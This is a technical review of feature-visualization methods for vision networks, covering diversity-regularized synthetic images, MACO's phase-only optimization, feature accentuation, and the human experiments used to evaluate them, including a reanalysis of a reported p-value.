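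For this purpose, a difference that doesn't affect the unit is a finding, not an error, but it is hard to communicate. Viewers who know that the images were pushed apart can treat whatever varies as irrelevant and whatever stays the same as important, but others may reasonably assume that a single eye among nine textures matters. Cadena and colleagues worked mainly on early layers, where the images are small patches of texture and shape, and did not test whether people could use the images to predict a unit's behaviour.

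### The human tests already used varied sets

A lack of variety does not seem to fully explain why synthetic images did badly in the human tests. Borowski and colleagues used the diversity term in every display with more than one synthetic image, and Zimmermann and colleagues used it for the nine synthetic images in the 2021 occlusion task. Synthetic images still did not beat photographs in either study.

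The diversity term may have made some images worse. Borowski and colleagues describe a unit in an early layer for which the photographs showed a clear contrast between horizontal and vertical stripes, while the lines in the synthetic images seemed to run in random directions. They suspected that this was partly due to the diversity term, along with settings that nobody had tuned for that layer. Any effect on accuracy was small, as seven of ten participants answered correctly with the synthetic images and eight with the photographs. They also had the impression that units were harder to interpret when the reference images were diverse, whether synthetic or natural.

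The remaining objection is that both studies used a single network and its published settings. A value of λ that gives useful variety for one unit may have no effect on another's images, or may ruin them.

### Nine networks, with the variety adjusted for each unit

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues ran a much larger version of the activation-prediction task that dealt with part of this objection. Their main question was whether larger networks, or networks trained on more data, have units that are easier to understand. They chose nine networks:

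- **Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet:** GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-B, which range from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters.
- **A transformer trained on ImageNet:** ViT-B.
- **Networks trained on 400 million captioned images:** CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B.
- **A network trained to resist adversarial examples:** a robust version of ResNet-50.

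Zimmermann and colleagues picked 84 units at random from each network and again showed nine reference images from each extreme. Each crowd worker did 40 real trials, with feedback, and five obvious ones as attention checks. For every network and type of reference image, they recruited until 63 people had passed the quality checks, which gave 30 responses per unit. The full dataset, which includes harder versions of the task, covers 767 units and contains 133,310 responses from more than 1,900 people. The main analysis used only the 76,000 responses that passed the checks.

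The researchers found that no fixed value of λ worked across networks. The best value could differ even between two units in the same layer. They therefore searched for it separately for each unit:

1. Find the highest activation that any photograph in the dataset produces.
2. Optimize images without the diversity term and confirm that they exceed it.
3. Add the term with λ = 1 and multiply λ by ten until the images no longer activate the unit as strongly as the best photograph.
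4. Narrow down the limit with six steps of binary search, each of which halves the remaining range.
5. Keep the largest λ that passed.

They also let the number of optimization steps vary, with a minimum of 2,500, because a stronger diversity term slows the optimization. Each round of the search took between 2 and 90 minutes on a graphics processor. Wide layers took longest because the Gram matrix has an entry for every pair of channels.

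Participants did better with natural exemplars than with synthetic images for all seven networks tested with both. The study left out synthetic images for the two transformers because the standard method did not produce coherent ones. The one published adaptation for transformers adds a lot of noise during optimization, which Zimmermann and colleagues considered hard to justify. With natural exemplars, scores were around 80% for all nine networks, and none of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. With synthetic images, scores seemed, if anything, to be lower for networks that classified ImageNet more accurately.

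Participants were also worse at judging whether their answers were right when they saw synthetic images. With photographs, their confident answers were correct more often than their hesitant ones for almost every network, but with synthetic images this was true for at most two.

The researchers also tested a harder version of the task on ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart. They replaced the most extreme query photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, still far above an ordinary image. Scores fell almost to chance with synthetic references and dropped sharply with natural ones, so people's understanding of the units was shallow with either kind of image. Varied images might have been expected to help, since they should show more of what a unit responds to than the single pattern that activates it most.

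Given the search for λ, it is hard to argue that the synthetic images did worse than photographs because they were too alike, but they may have been too different. The procedure always took as much variety as the activation limit allowed, and that limit was loose. If synthetic images activate units about ten times as strongly as photographs do, as they did in the 2020 study of GoogLeNet, the 2023 rule could give up as much as nine-tenths of the activation for variety, whereas Cadena and colleagues allowed a loss of one-tenth. Images made under such a loose limit could easily include irrelevant features such as eyes. The method's other settings still came from work on GoogLeNet, which may have put the remaining networks at a disadvantage.

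### The network trained to resist adversarial examples

The robust ResNet-50 can be used to test a different explanation for the poor results. If optimized images are hard to read because the optimizer exploits adversarial patterns, a network less vulnerable to those patterns should yield clearer images. Earlier researchers had reported that the visualizations of robust networks looked better, but they were judging appearance.

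Participants did substantially and significantly better with synthetic images of the robust ResNet-50 than with those of the ordinary one. The robust network's synthetic images were also more helpful than those of every other network except GoogLeNet. Natural exemplars were still far more helpful, even for the robust network.

This was the clearest improvement in synthetic images that the study found, and it came from changing the network rather than the way of drawing the images. That limits its practical use, because a researcher who wants to explain an existing network can't assume that a robust replacement will have the same units. But the result suggests that adversarial patterns are part of the problem, and that removing many of them is not enough for synthetic images to do as well as photographs.

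### No study has varied diversity alone

No published experiment appears to have measured how the diversity term alone affects people. Borowski and colleagues came closest by comparing one reference image with nine, but the nine synthetic images were also more varied, so the gain could have come from the number of images or their variety.

A direct test would show one group nine images made with the term and another group nine images from separate runs without it, using the same units and query photographs. It should also include a moderate value of λ, since the 2023 study used only the largest value its limit allowed. Polysemantic units would need to be analyzed separately. Variety should help most when a unit responds to cats, foxes and cars, and it may do harm when a unit responds only to fur, so an average over randomly chosen units could hide both effects. For a fair comparison, the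 test would also need to vary the photographs, showing one group the strongest exemplars and another group one exemplar from each cluster.

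## Fixing the frequency spectrum to that of natural images: MACO

Paired displays and varied sets usually rely on the 2017 optimization method, which often fails on newer networks such as transformers. In 2023, Fel and colleagues proposed *magnitude-constrained optimization*, or MACO, to make readable images for such networks. Like the 2017 method, it builds an image from waves instead of pixels, but the optimizer can change only each wave's position, not its strength.

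### Too much fine detail

To find out what goes wrong, Fel and colleagues first used the 2017 method, which they call the Fourier method, to make ten visualizations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer (ViT). They compared the average energy of these images at each frequency with that of the ImageNet training photographs. The visualizations had much more energy at high frequencies. Visualizations of older networks such as LeNet and VGG did not have this excess.

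The Fourier method's low-frequency boost is meant to prevent this, but it doesn't limit the high frequencies. Fel and colleagues suspect that the boost stops working on very deep networks. The usual remedy is to apply more random transformations during optimization, but they report that the method failed on modern networks no matter how many were applied.

### Magnitude and phase

Each wave in an image has a *magnitude*, which is its strength, and a *phase*, which is its position. Take a row of eight pixels, numbered x = 0 to 7, whose brightness follows a single wave:

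brightness = r · cos(2πx/8 + φ),

where r is the magnitude, φ is the phase and 0 stands for medium grey.

| r | φ | Brightness of the eight pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10, 7, 0, −7, −10, −7, 0, 7 |
| 10 | −π/2 | 0, 7, 10, 7, 0, −7, −10, −7 |
| 20 | 0 | 20, 14, 0, −14, −20, −14, 0, 14 |

Changing the phase moves the bright peak two pixels to the right. Doubling the magnitude doubles the contrast and leaves the peak where it was.

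The phases of the waves in an image determine the shapes in it. For example, sin(t) + ⅓ sin(3t) combines a broad wave with a finer, weaker one. Both rise at t = 0, so the brightness climbs steeply there and forms an edge. Moving the finer wave by half a cycle gives sin(t) − ⅓ sin(3t). The broad wave still rises at t = 0 but the finer one falls, so the edge disappears, although neither magnitude has changed.

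The same is true of photographs. Gladilin and Eils (2015), in *On the role of spatial phase and phase correlation in vision, illusion, and cognition*, rebuilt a photograph from its phases alone, with all the magnitudes set equal, and got something like a sketch of its edges. When they used the magnitudes alone, the edges disappeared completely. *A Motion Detection Algorithm Using Local Phase Information* describes a classic demonstration that swaps the phases of two photographs. Each resulting image is slightly smeared but looks mostly like the photograph its phases came from.

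This suggested to Fel and colleagues that an optimizer could produce recognizable objects by changing only the phases, while keeping the magnitudes at values typical of photographs.

### How MACO makes an image

The Fourier method stores each wave as a complex number, a + ib, and adjusts a and b freely. The wave's magnitude is √(a² + b²), so the optimizer can make any wave as strong as it likes. MACO writes the same number as r·e^(iφ), which separates magnitude from phase, and fixes r at the average magnitude of that wave across ImageNet. In the notation used for the Fourier method, where f is the unit's activation, F⁻¹ the inverse Fourier transform and τ a random transformation, the objective is

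φ* = arg max E[ f( τ( F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)) ) ) ], and then x* = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ*)).

The program works as follows:

1. Choose a random phase between −π and π for every wave.
2. Combine the phases with the fixed magnitudes and invert the result to get an image.
3. Add random noise to the image, cut out a random part and enlarge it to full size.
4. Compute how the unit's activation would change with each phase, and adjust the phases to raise it.
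5. Return to step 2, for 256 steps in total.

MACO needs to compute the average magnitudes only once. It adjusts half as many numbers as the Fourier method and has no penalty weight λ or low-frequency boost to tune.

The noise in step 3 changes each pixel by up to 0.1 in either direction, which makes it harder for a faint pattern that depends on exact pixel values to excite the unit. The crop covers a quarter of the image on average, so an image scores highest if almost any quarter of it excites the unit. This probably leads the optimizer to repeat an object across the frame. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, criticized MACO's class images as highly repetitive.

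MACO also produces a *transparency mask*, which fades the parts of the image that matter least to the unit. To adjust the phases, the program computes how the activation depends on each pixel. MACO adds up the absolute values of these pixel gradients over all the steps, which takes almost no extra computation. Pixels with large totals stay visible, and the rest become transparent. The mask is meant to keep viewers from reading meaning into background clutter.

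### What a fixed spectrum rules out

The constraint is a drawback if a unit responds to something with an unusual spectrum. *Different symmetries, different mechanisms*, a study of how people see symmetry, notes that phase carries most of the structure of natural scenes, but magnitude carries that of patterns with many regular repetitions. A regular grid has nearly all its energy in a few waves, whereas the ImageNet average spreads energy over all of them. MACO therefore can't fill an image with a clean grid, even if that is what the unit responds to most. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) judged MACO too constrained even when the magnitudes came from the photograph being modified.

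Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that a visualization may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature the network relies on, meaning one that happens to accompany a class in the training data but isn't part of it. The excess fine detail could itself be evidence of what the network responds to, although frequency measurements by Muzellec and colleagues suggest that much of it comes from the network's architecture.

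### The automatic scores

In 2023 there was no standard way to score feature visualizations, so Fel and colleagues proposed three measures, which they described as the first attempt at a systematic evaluation:

- **Plausibility** is the distance from a visualization to photographs of the same class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. Lower is better.
- **Fréchet inception distance (FID)** compares a whole set of visualizations with a set of photographs. Lower is better.
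- **Transferability** is the share of visualizations that other networks assign to the intended class. Higher is better, because an image that exploits one network's quirks is less likely to convince others.

To compute FID, a program runs both sets of images through Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and records the numbers in a late layer. For each set it calculates the average of these numbers, μ, and a table of how they vary together, Σ. The distance is

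FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2) ),

where Tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. Two sets with the same averages and the same variation score 0.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO on ViT, on FlexiViT (a transformer that can divide images into patches of different sizes) and on ResNetV2, a convolutional network. For each network, they made one image for each of 500 ImageNet classes. They compared MACO with the Fourier method and with direct optimization of pixels, using ten kinds of random transformation for both of these other methods.

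| Score | Network | MACO | Fourier method | Pixel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility distance | FlexiViT | 1473 | 1815 | 1866 |
| | ViT | 1097 | 1817 | 1920 |
| | ResNetV2 | 1248 | 1837 | 1933 |
| FID | FlexiViT | 230.68 | 250.25 | 247.12 |
| | ViT | 241.68 | 257.81 | 268.59 |
| | ResNetV2 | 312.66 | 318.15 | 346.41 |
| Transferability (average of six classifiers) | FlexiViT | 81% | 40% | not reported |
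| | ViT | 64% | 40% | not reported |
| | ResNetV2 | 91% | 38% | not reported |

MACO had the best score in every row, but its margins varied. Its FID was only 2% to 8% lower than the Fourier method's, while its plausibility distance was 19% to 40% lower. The largest difference was in transferability. For instance, VGG16 recognized the intended class in 90% of the MACO images made for ResNetV2 and 20% of the Fourier ones.

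A lower FID does not necessarily mean that images look better. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, found that the numbers FID uses are closely tied to ImageNet classes. They could lower a generator's FID substantially, without improving image quality, just by matching how often Inception's top guesses fell in each class. Other classifiers recognize MACO's images more easily, so some of its FID advantage may come from this rather than from a more natural appearance.

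### More natural images can activate the unit less

Fel's thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), covers MACO and includes an ablation using FlexiViT. The ablation removes components of the method to see what each contributes. Each row marked "then" also lacks everything removed in the rows above it. The plausibility distances are on a different scale from those in the main comparison.

| Version | Plausibility distance | FID | Class score |
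|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.68 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Then without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Then without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

The class score is the activation that the optimizer tries to raise. Removing the crops and noise more than doubled it, from 5.05 to 11.7, but moved the images further from real photographs on both measures. The lower score with crops and noise isn't necessarily a fault, since images that activate a unit far more than photographs do may be a poor guide to how it responds to ordinary inputs.

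The table also suggests that the fixed spectrum is not the main reason for MACO's good FID. With every transformation removed, MACO's FID was slightly worse than the Fourier method's (324.5 against 312.5). The random crops produced the largest improvement. When Görgün and colleagues later gave the Fourier method the same crops and noise as MACO, it had the lower FID on some networks and MACO did on others.

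### What people could predict with MACO

Fel and colleagues also tested MACO on people using a version of the occlusion task, in which participants choose which of two partly covered copies of a photograph activates the unit more. They recruited 191 people through the online platform Prolific in September 2023 and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174.

Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group saw images made with the Fourier method, one saw MACO images with the transparency mask, and one saw MACO images without it. A control group saw no visualizations. Each unit's display had four images in a two-by-two grid, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues had shown nine.

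The units were outputs for 19 ImageNet classes, including peacock, llama, cowboy boot, broccoli and hot dog, in three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT. Every participant did 57 trials, one for each combination of class and network, and never saw the same photograph twice. Participants got feedback on the six practice trials but not on the main ones.

In the 2021 version of the task, a program put one of the two patches where it left the activation highest. For a class output, this spot was often in the background, which made the answer obvious. In a pilot study with 42 people, those who saw no visualizations still answered correctly in 83% of trials. For the main study, the researchers therefore put that patch on an object of another class or on a different part of the same object.

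They analyzed the answers with a regression that allowed for differences between participants and between classes. It measures effects in log-odds. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm.

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask vs no visualizations | 0.92 | 2.5 | < 0.0001 |
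| MACO with mask vs no visualizations | 0.69 | 2.0 | < 0.0001 |
| MACO without mask vs Fourier method | 0.66 | 1.9 | < 0.0001 |
| MACO with mask vs Fourier method | 0.43 | 1.5 | 0.005 |

Each difference has a standard error of 0.13. If people without visualizations were right 60% of the time, these effects would raise accuracy to 79% for MACO without the mask, 75% for MACO with it, and about 66% for the Fourier method. MACO's gains are large for a task in which no display had raised accuracy by more than seven points in 2021.

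The Fourier group did not differ significantly from the control group, but this doesn't show that the Fourier images were useless. The figures in the table imply an advantage of 0.26 over no visualizations, which is too small for a study of this size to confirm after correcting for multiple comparisons. It is close to the gain from synthetic images in 2021, which works out to 0.30 in log-odds.

The mask did not help either. People who saw it scored slightly lower than those who saw the full MACO images, but the difference wasn't significant.

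Participants found ViT the hardest network to predict. Their log-odds of a correct answer were 0.49 higher for ResNet50 than for ViT and 0.35 higher for VGG16 than for ViT (p < 0.0001 for both). ResNet50 and VGG16 differed by only 0.13 (p = 0.056). These figures combine all four groups, including people who saw no visualizations, so they may partly reflect how hard the covered photographs were rather than how clear each network's visualizations were. Fel and colleagues did not report how much MACO helped for each network. They chose a regression that assumes the same benefit for all three because letting the benefit vary did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity.

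### No photographs and no inner units

The study shows that people can use MACO images better than Fourier images. It can't show whether MACO images explain a unit as well as photographs do, because no group saw natural exemplars. The scores also can't be compared with those of the people who saw photographs in 2021, because the units, the patches and the number of reference images were all different.

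The choice of units matters most, because a participant who recognizes a peacock in the visualization can pick the copy in which more of the peacock is visible. The test may therefore measure how easily people can identify the class, which four photographs of peacocks would make very easy. The word "peacock" might work just as well. Testing a group that saw only the class name would show whether people learn anything more about the network from MACO images.

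Inner units rarely have such a name, and researchers most need help with these units. Fel and colleagues published MACO images for channels in several layers of FlexiViT, but their three automatic scores apply only to class outputs, and participants in the human study did not see the channel images. The thesis adds that testing one unit at a time may not be advisable, since units can be polysemantic. It suggests repeating the study with *concepts*, which are patterns of activation across many units. Colin and colleagues used such patterns in 2026, but not to test MACO.

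### Realistic does not mean informative

Fel and colleagues warn that "generating realistic images does not necessarily imply effective explanation". They write that their automatic scores support the claim that MACO images are closer to natural ones, but do not show that the images help people understand a network. They say photographs had earlier outperformed feature visualizations partly because the synthetic images looked unrealistic and partly because researchers used them on their own.

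They recommend using MACO alongside other methods. Their website, Lens, shows the most important concepts that a ResNet50 uses for each ImageNet class, with a MACO image for each concept. Clicking an image shows the pieces of photographs that activate the concept most strongly, so visitors can check their reading of the synthetic image against real examples.

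## Starting the optimization from a photograph: feature accentuation

MACO and the earlier methods try to show what excites a unit most. The result often does little to explain why the unit responded to a particular photograph, such as one that the network misclassified. Chris Hamblin and colleagues introduced *feature accentuation* in *Feature Accentuation* to help explain such responses. This form of feature visualization starts from the photograph (the *seed image*) and exaggerates whatever in it excites the unit.

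### Explaining one photograph

Hamblin and colleagues describe an iguana photograph that activates several class outputs of InceptionV1. A heatmap marks the part of the photograph that matters to each class, but it doesn't show what in that part activates the output. An ordinary feature visualization shows an ideal example of each class, which is hard to relate to the iguana. Feature accentuation produces a copy of the photograph for each class, altered just enough to look more like that class.

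The method can also help explain a network's mistakes. When the network labelled a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, accentuating the truck output turned a wrinkled curtain into something like the side of a truck. The network also labelled an archery photograph as a chainsaw, apparently because the orange-tipped arrows resembled a handle and their grey shafts a blade. These explanations are plausible, but they are the researchers' interpretations of the altered images.

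Accentuating a photograph can help explain why a unit responds to that photograph, but it doesn't show everything the unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to cats, foxes and cars, and the photograph shows a car. A feature visualization of a cat's face would correctly show one thing the unit responds to, but it wouldn't explain the response to this photograph. An accentuated copy may show that the headlights matter, but not that the unit also responds to cats. A researcher would have to accentuate many different photographs to learn about the whole unit. Hamblin and colleagues did this for some hidden channels and found that the same channel responded to quite different things.

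### The objective

Earlier attempts to start from a photograph usually failed in one of two ways. Without a constraint, the optimizer covered the whole image with hallucinated shapes, as in Google's DeepDream pictures of 2015. When constrained to stay close to the original, it made an adversarial change that raised the activation but was invisible to people. Other researchers had avoided both problems by using networks trained to resist adversarial examples or by adding a generative model to guide the optimization. Hamblin and colleagues wanted a method that worked on ordinary networks without a second model, so that everything in the result would come from the network under study.

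Write x₀ for the seed image, x for the altered copy, f for the unit's activation and g for the list of all activations in an early layer. The program looks for the image x that maximizes

E[ f(τ(x)) − λ‖g(τ(x)) − g(τ(x₀))‖ ].

The first term rewards activation, and the second, with weight λ, penalizes the distance between the early layer's representations of the altered image and the seed. τ is a random crop with added noise, and the program averages over 16 of these at each step.

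The program applies the same crop to both images before it compares them. If it compared the iguana's head in one image with its tail in the other, the distance would mostly reflect the different framing rather than the optimizer's changes.

As in the 2017 method, the optimizer adjusts wave coefficients, but it runs for only 100 steps. Hamblin and colleagues found that a learning rate that works when starting from noise can be too high when starting from a photograph, because the first few steps may take the image so far from the photograph that it never returns.

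Small crops make the altered details sharper, but using only small crops scatters tiny hallucinated objects across the image. Hamblin and colleagues therefore mixed crops with sides from 5% to 99% of the image's side length.

### Why the penalty doesn't compare pixels

A simpler penalty would add up the differences between corresponding pixels. Hamblin and colleagues use two slightly different shades of grey to explain why this fails. The table uses a row of four pixels, with brightness 100 for the darker shade and 104 for the lighter. The edge outputs are the differences between neighbouring pixels, roughly what a simple edge detector in an early layer computes.

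| Image | Pixels | Pixel distance from dark grey | Edge outputs | Edge distance from dark grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark grey | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Light grey | 104, 104, 104, 104 | 8.0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Stripes | 100, 104, 100, 104 | 5.7 | 4, −4, 4 | 6.9 |

The stripes are closer to dark grey in pixel distance than light grey is. But a person can see faint stripes even when the two plain greys look identical, and a network's early layers are sensitive to them too. A pixel penalty is small for faint patterns, so the optimizer adds them everywhere, including the background, to raise the activation. Penalizing early-layer activations instead discourages these patterns strongly, so the changes concentrate on the objects the unit responds to, and any changes to the background are smooth.

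A penalty at a later layer produces distorted pictures, because later layers discard many details of an image and the penalty lets those details change. Several early layers worked about equally well. Hamblin and colleagues mostly used mixed3a for InceptionV1, and a layer about a quarter of the way through for four other convolutional networks.

### Choosing λ

If λ is too small, the photograph changes all over and the result no longer explains it. If λ is too large, the result looks the same as the photograph. At values in between, changing λ visibly changes the result.

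Hamblin and colleagues looked for this range by measuring how far the altered image had moved from the seed in the penalized layer. They accentuated 50 random photographs in both InceptionV1 and VGG11, each towards the network's second-choice class, with values of λ from one millionth to one million. The useful range differed greatly between the two networks but was similar across photographs within each network. A researcher may therefore need to find λ only once for a given network and layer. This would be an advantage over the diversity term, whose best weight varied even between units in the same layer.

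But even with a similar range, the best value may still differ between photographs, and no formula gives the right amount of exaggeration. When Hamblin and colleagues compared different versions of their method, they made each image with six values of λ and kept the one that looked most natural to them.

### The iguana that becomes a school bus

Feature accentuation can also add things that were not in the photograph. Hamblin and colleagues accentuated the iguana photograph towards the classes whose outputs it inhibited most, including "school bus". The optimizer changed the picture towards a school bus, although the network had detected nothing like one in the original. A viewer would be wrong to see the result as an exaggeration of what was already there.

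The amount of change is also misleading, because a large change can mean that the feature was absent from the photograph. A photograph that already shows an ideal school bus barely changes, since there is little left to improve, while an unrelated photograph changes a lot.

To deal with this, Hamblin and colleagues add a mask that hides the parts of the altered image where the original didn't excite the unit. They make the mask from a heatmap of the original photograph. For a hidden channel, the heatmap can be the channel's activations at each position. For a class output, they use Grad-CAM, a common method that estimates how much each region contributes to a class.

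Most heatmaps use a separate scale for each photograph, so the strongest region always looks important, even if it barely affects the unit. Hamblin and colleagues instead set the scale using heatmaps from a set of photographs. The user chooses two percentiles of the values across the set. Regions below the lower percentile are hidden, regions above the upper percentile are fully visible, and regions between them are partly transparent.

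For example, suppose the two percentiles are at values of 2 and 10. A region with a value of 6 is half visible, because (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. If the highest value for "school bus" in the iguana photograph is 1, the mask hides the whole picture. If the scale were based on that photograph alone, 1 would be the maximum and the false school bus would stay visible. However, any errors in the heatmap carry over to the mask, and the user has to choose the percentiles.

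### Following the same path through the network

An optimized image can excite a unit by activating different units in earlier layers than photographs do. Hamblin and colleagues checked for this with a *path-similarity* measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It calculates the correlation, at each layer, between the activations that two images produce. A low correlation means the network processes the images differently, even if both get a high score for the same class.

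The test used 1,751 photographs from 50 random ImageNet classes, all of them photographs that InceptionV1 had classified correctly. Hamblin and colleagues accentuated each photograph towards its own class, with λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. They then compared each result with other photographs of the class, leaving out the starting photograph because it would be trivially similar to the result.

Conventional feature visualizations correlated weakly with the photographs in most layers. Accentuated images correlated more strongly with the photographs than the photographs did with one another, which Hamblin and colleagues call "super-natural". A moderate penalty, set by λ, gave higher correlations than no penalty, while a strong penalty gave very high correlations in early layers but lower ones in later layers.

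The result is good evidence that, for these photographs, the optimizer did not reach a high class score by a separate adversarial route. But the result follows partly from the design, because every accentuated image began as a correctly classified photograph of the right class, and the penalty kept its early-layer activations close to those of the original photograph.

A correlation above the natural level also does not mean that the images are more natural than photographs. Suppose a photograph's activations in some layer are the sum of a pattern common to its class and an equally strong pattern of its own. The correlation between two such photographs is 1/2. If accentuation doubles only the common pattern in one of them, their correlation becomes 2/√(5 × 2) = 0.63. Exaggerating the typical features of a class, as a caricature does, is therefore enough to produce a "super-natural" score.

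Hamblin and colleagues also compared the accentuated images with their own seeds and concluded that an image can score high for class similarity without following its seed closely. It can instead use pathways that occur in other photographs. Such an image shows what is typical of the class, which may not be what the network responded to in the one photograph the method is meant to explain. The test covered only correct classifications, so it can't show whether accentuated misclassifications, such as the barber shop, follow the path that led to the mistake.

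Hamblin and colleagues also tested whether the images depend on what the network has learned. They accentuated a photograph of a junco, a small bird, towards four bird classes while replacing more and more of the network's trained weights with random ones. The changes stopped resembling the intended birds, and eventually the penalty dominated and the photograph stopped changing. The method passed this test, although the test used only one photograph.

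### The human experiment

Hamblin and colleagues also tested whether an accentuated image helps people predict how a unit responds to similar photographs. They compared it with a natural exemplar and with no explanation. They left out conventional feature visualizations because earlier studies had found exemplars more helpful, so the experiment doesn't show how much starting from a photograph improves on the 2017 method.

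They chose 50 units at random from mixed4e, a layer in the later part of InceptionV1. Instead of whole photographs, they used crops that covered roughly the area affecting the unit at one position. These came from ImageNet's validation set, which gave 2.45 million activations per unit. For each unit, a program selected four crops, all from different photographs:

1. **The natural exemplar** activated the unit more strongly than any other crop.
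2. **The target** was the image to be explained. Out of the unit's 1,000 strongest activations, the program picked the crop that was least similar to the exemplar, judging by the cosine similarity of their activations in mixed4e.
3. **The wrong answer** was the crop most similar to the target among those that didn't activate the unit at all.
4. **The right answer** activated the unit as strongly as possible while being about as similar to the target as the wrong answer was (within 0.05).

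The participant had to choose which of the last two crops activated the unit more. Because both were about equally similar to the target, general resemblance to it should not have revealed the answer. The program made the accentuated image by optimizing a copy of the target for 100 steps with λ = 0.1.

Hamblin and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific and paid them $1 for about five minutes. They excluded anyone whose time or accuracy was more than three standard deviations from the average.

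| Explanation | Participants | Accuracy ± standard error | Units for which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 50.3 ± 5.05% | 17 |
| One natural exemplar | 97 | 55.9 ± 5.04% | 14 |
| Accentuated target | 98 | 58.4 ± 4.98% | 22 |

The paper reports 298 participants in total, but the three groups add up to 293. The last column adds up to 53, presumably because of ties.

Hamblin and colleagues concluded that accentuation led to better predictions than the natural exemplar did, on average across features (two-sample t-test, p = 0.021). The difference was 2.5 percentage points, and even with accentuation, people were only about eight points above chance.

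### Where the p-value comes from

The p-value is inconsistent with the standard errors. If each group's score has a standard error of about 5 points, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 (√(5.04² + 4.98²) = 7.1). A difference of 2.5 points would then be far from significant, with p around 0.7.

Neither the main text nor the appendix of the June 2024 revision of *Feature Accentuation* states whether the t-test compared participants or units. The published standard errors match the formula for a proportion p from n independent answers, √(p(1 − p)/n). For the accentuation group, √(0.584 × 0.416/98) is 4.98%, the published figure. The formula also reproduces the figures for the other two groups, with n = 97 and n = 98. The standard errors therefore appear to treat each participant as having given a single answer, and 293 is probably the correct total number of participants.

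But participants almost certainly gave many answers each. Five minutes is about right for 50 quick choices, and excluding people for unusual accuracy would make no sense if each had answered only once. If everyone answered all 50 trials, there were 50 times as many answers, and each group's standard error falls to about 0.7 points. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then about 1.0, which gives p ≈ 0.01.

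The published p-value of 0.021 fits this explanation if the standard deviation between participants' scores was about 7.5 points, slightly more than the roughly 7.0 that guessing alone would produce. So the t-test probably compared the average scores of 98 people with those of 97 others, and the small p-value is believable.

A test of this kind shows that other people would probably also do slightly better with accentuation on these 50 units and these crops. It doesn't show whether accentuation would help with other units, which a researcher choosing a method needs to know. To find out, researchers have to treat the units as the sample and compare how much better or worse people did with accentuation on each one.

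With 50 units, an average advantage of 2.5 points reaches p = 0.05 only if its standard deviation across units is below about 9 points. Each unit has only about 98 answers per group, so chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 7 points. The result would therefore be significant only if the true advantage had a standard deviation across units of no more than about 5 points.

The effect of the explanations probably varied much more between units than chance alone would produce. If every unit had followed the overall averages, "no explanation" would have been the best condition for about three of the 50 units by chance. It was best or tied for best for 17, and the natural exemplar was best for only 14. The explanations evidently helped with some units and misled people about others. A test across units would therefore probably not find a significant difference between accentuation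 and the exemplar, though confirming this would require the answers for each unit.

### A weak set of photographs to beat

The natural exemplar was also at a disadvantage because the program chose the target for being unlike it, so the exemplar often showed something else that excites the unit. Hamblin and colleagues designed the comparison this way to test unusual responses, where a unit's strongest photograph might be a poor guide to why it responds to another one. This is a reasonable test of the method's purpose, but it provides little evidence about photographs in general.

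People also usually see more than one exemplar. In the activation-prediction task, Borowski and colleagues found that a single natural image helped people much less than nine from each end of the unit's range. The gap may differ for the harder choice between similar crops, but it suggests that a single photograph is a weak form of this explanation. With a polysemantic unit, nine photographs are also more likely than one to include an image that resembles the target.

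The most important missing control is the strongly activating photograph *most similar to the target*. The accentuated image had the advantage of being made from the target, and a similar photograph would have a comparable advantage. Such photographs were available, because the right answer in every trial was itself a crop that activated the unit and resembled the target. Another crop like it might have been a very good explanation.

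A second useful control would pair that photograph with a similar one that doesn't activate the unit. Viewers can compare an accentuated image with the original to see what changed. Two natural photographs also offer a contrast, but some of their differences won't matter to the unit. A third control would show the target with a heatmap, to test whether people learn anything from the altered details beyond where to look.

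Without these controls, the experiment can't separate the benefit of altering the photograph from the benefit of showing something close to the target. But both explanations did give people some usable information. If everyone answered all 50 trials, the leads over no explanation, 5.6 points for the exemplar and 8.1 for accentuation, are both too large to be chance differences between participants.

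Nobody appears to have made the opposite comparison either, using accentuated images in the activation-prediction task, where the aim is to explain a unit as a whole. A fair test might compare nine varied photographs with accentuated versions of the same nine, so that the two displays differ only in the accentuation.

### Later uses in brain research

No later study appears to have repeated the human experiment. Neuroscientists have used the method on networks that predict how parts of the brain respond to images. Prince, Park and colleagues (2024) applied it to models of different regions of the visual cortex.

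A year later, a team with several of the same members used feature accentuation to control the activity of real neurons. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (2025), Prince, Wang and colleagues recorded from face-responsive regions of two macaques' brains. For each recording site, they fitted two models that predict its response from a network's activations, one using an ordinary ResNet-50 and the other using a version trained to resist adversarial examples. Both models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

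The researchers then chose ten photographs and made 11 accentuated versions of each, with the model's predicted response rising steadily from below the original's level to above it. They showed these images to the monkey the next day. Across five sites in each animal, the average correlation between predicted and actual responses with the robust network was 0.855 in the first monkey and 0.711 in the second. With the ordinary network, it was 0.470 and 0.308.

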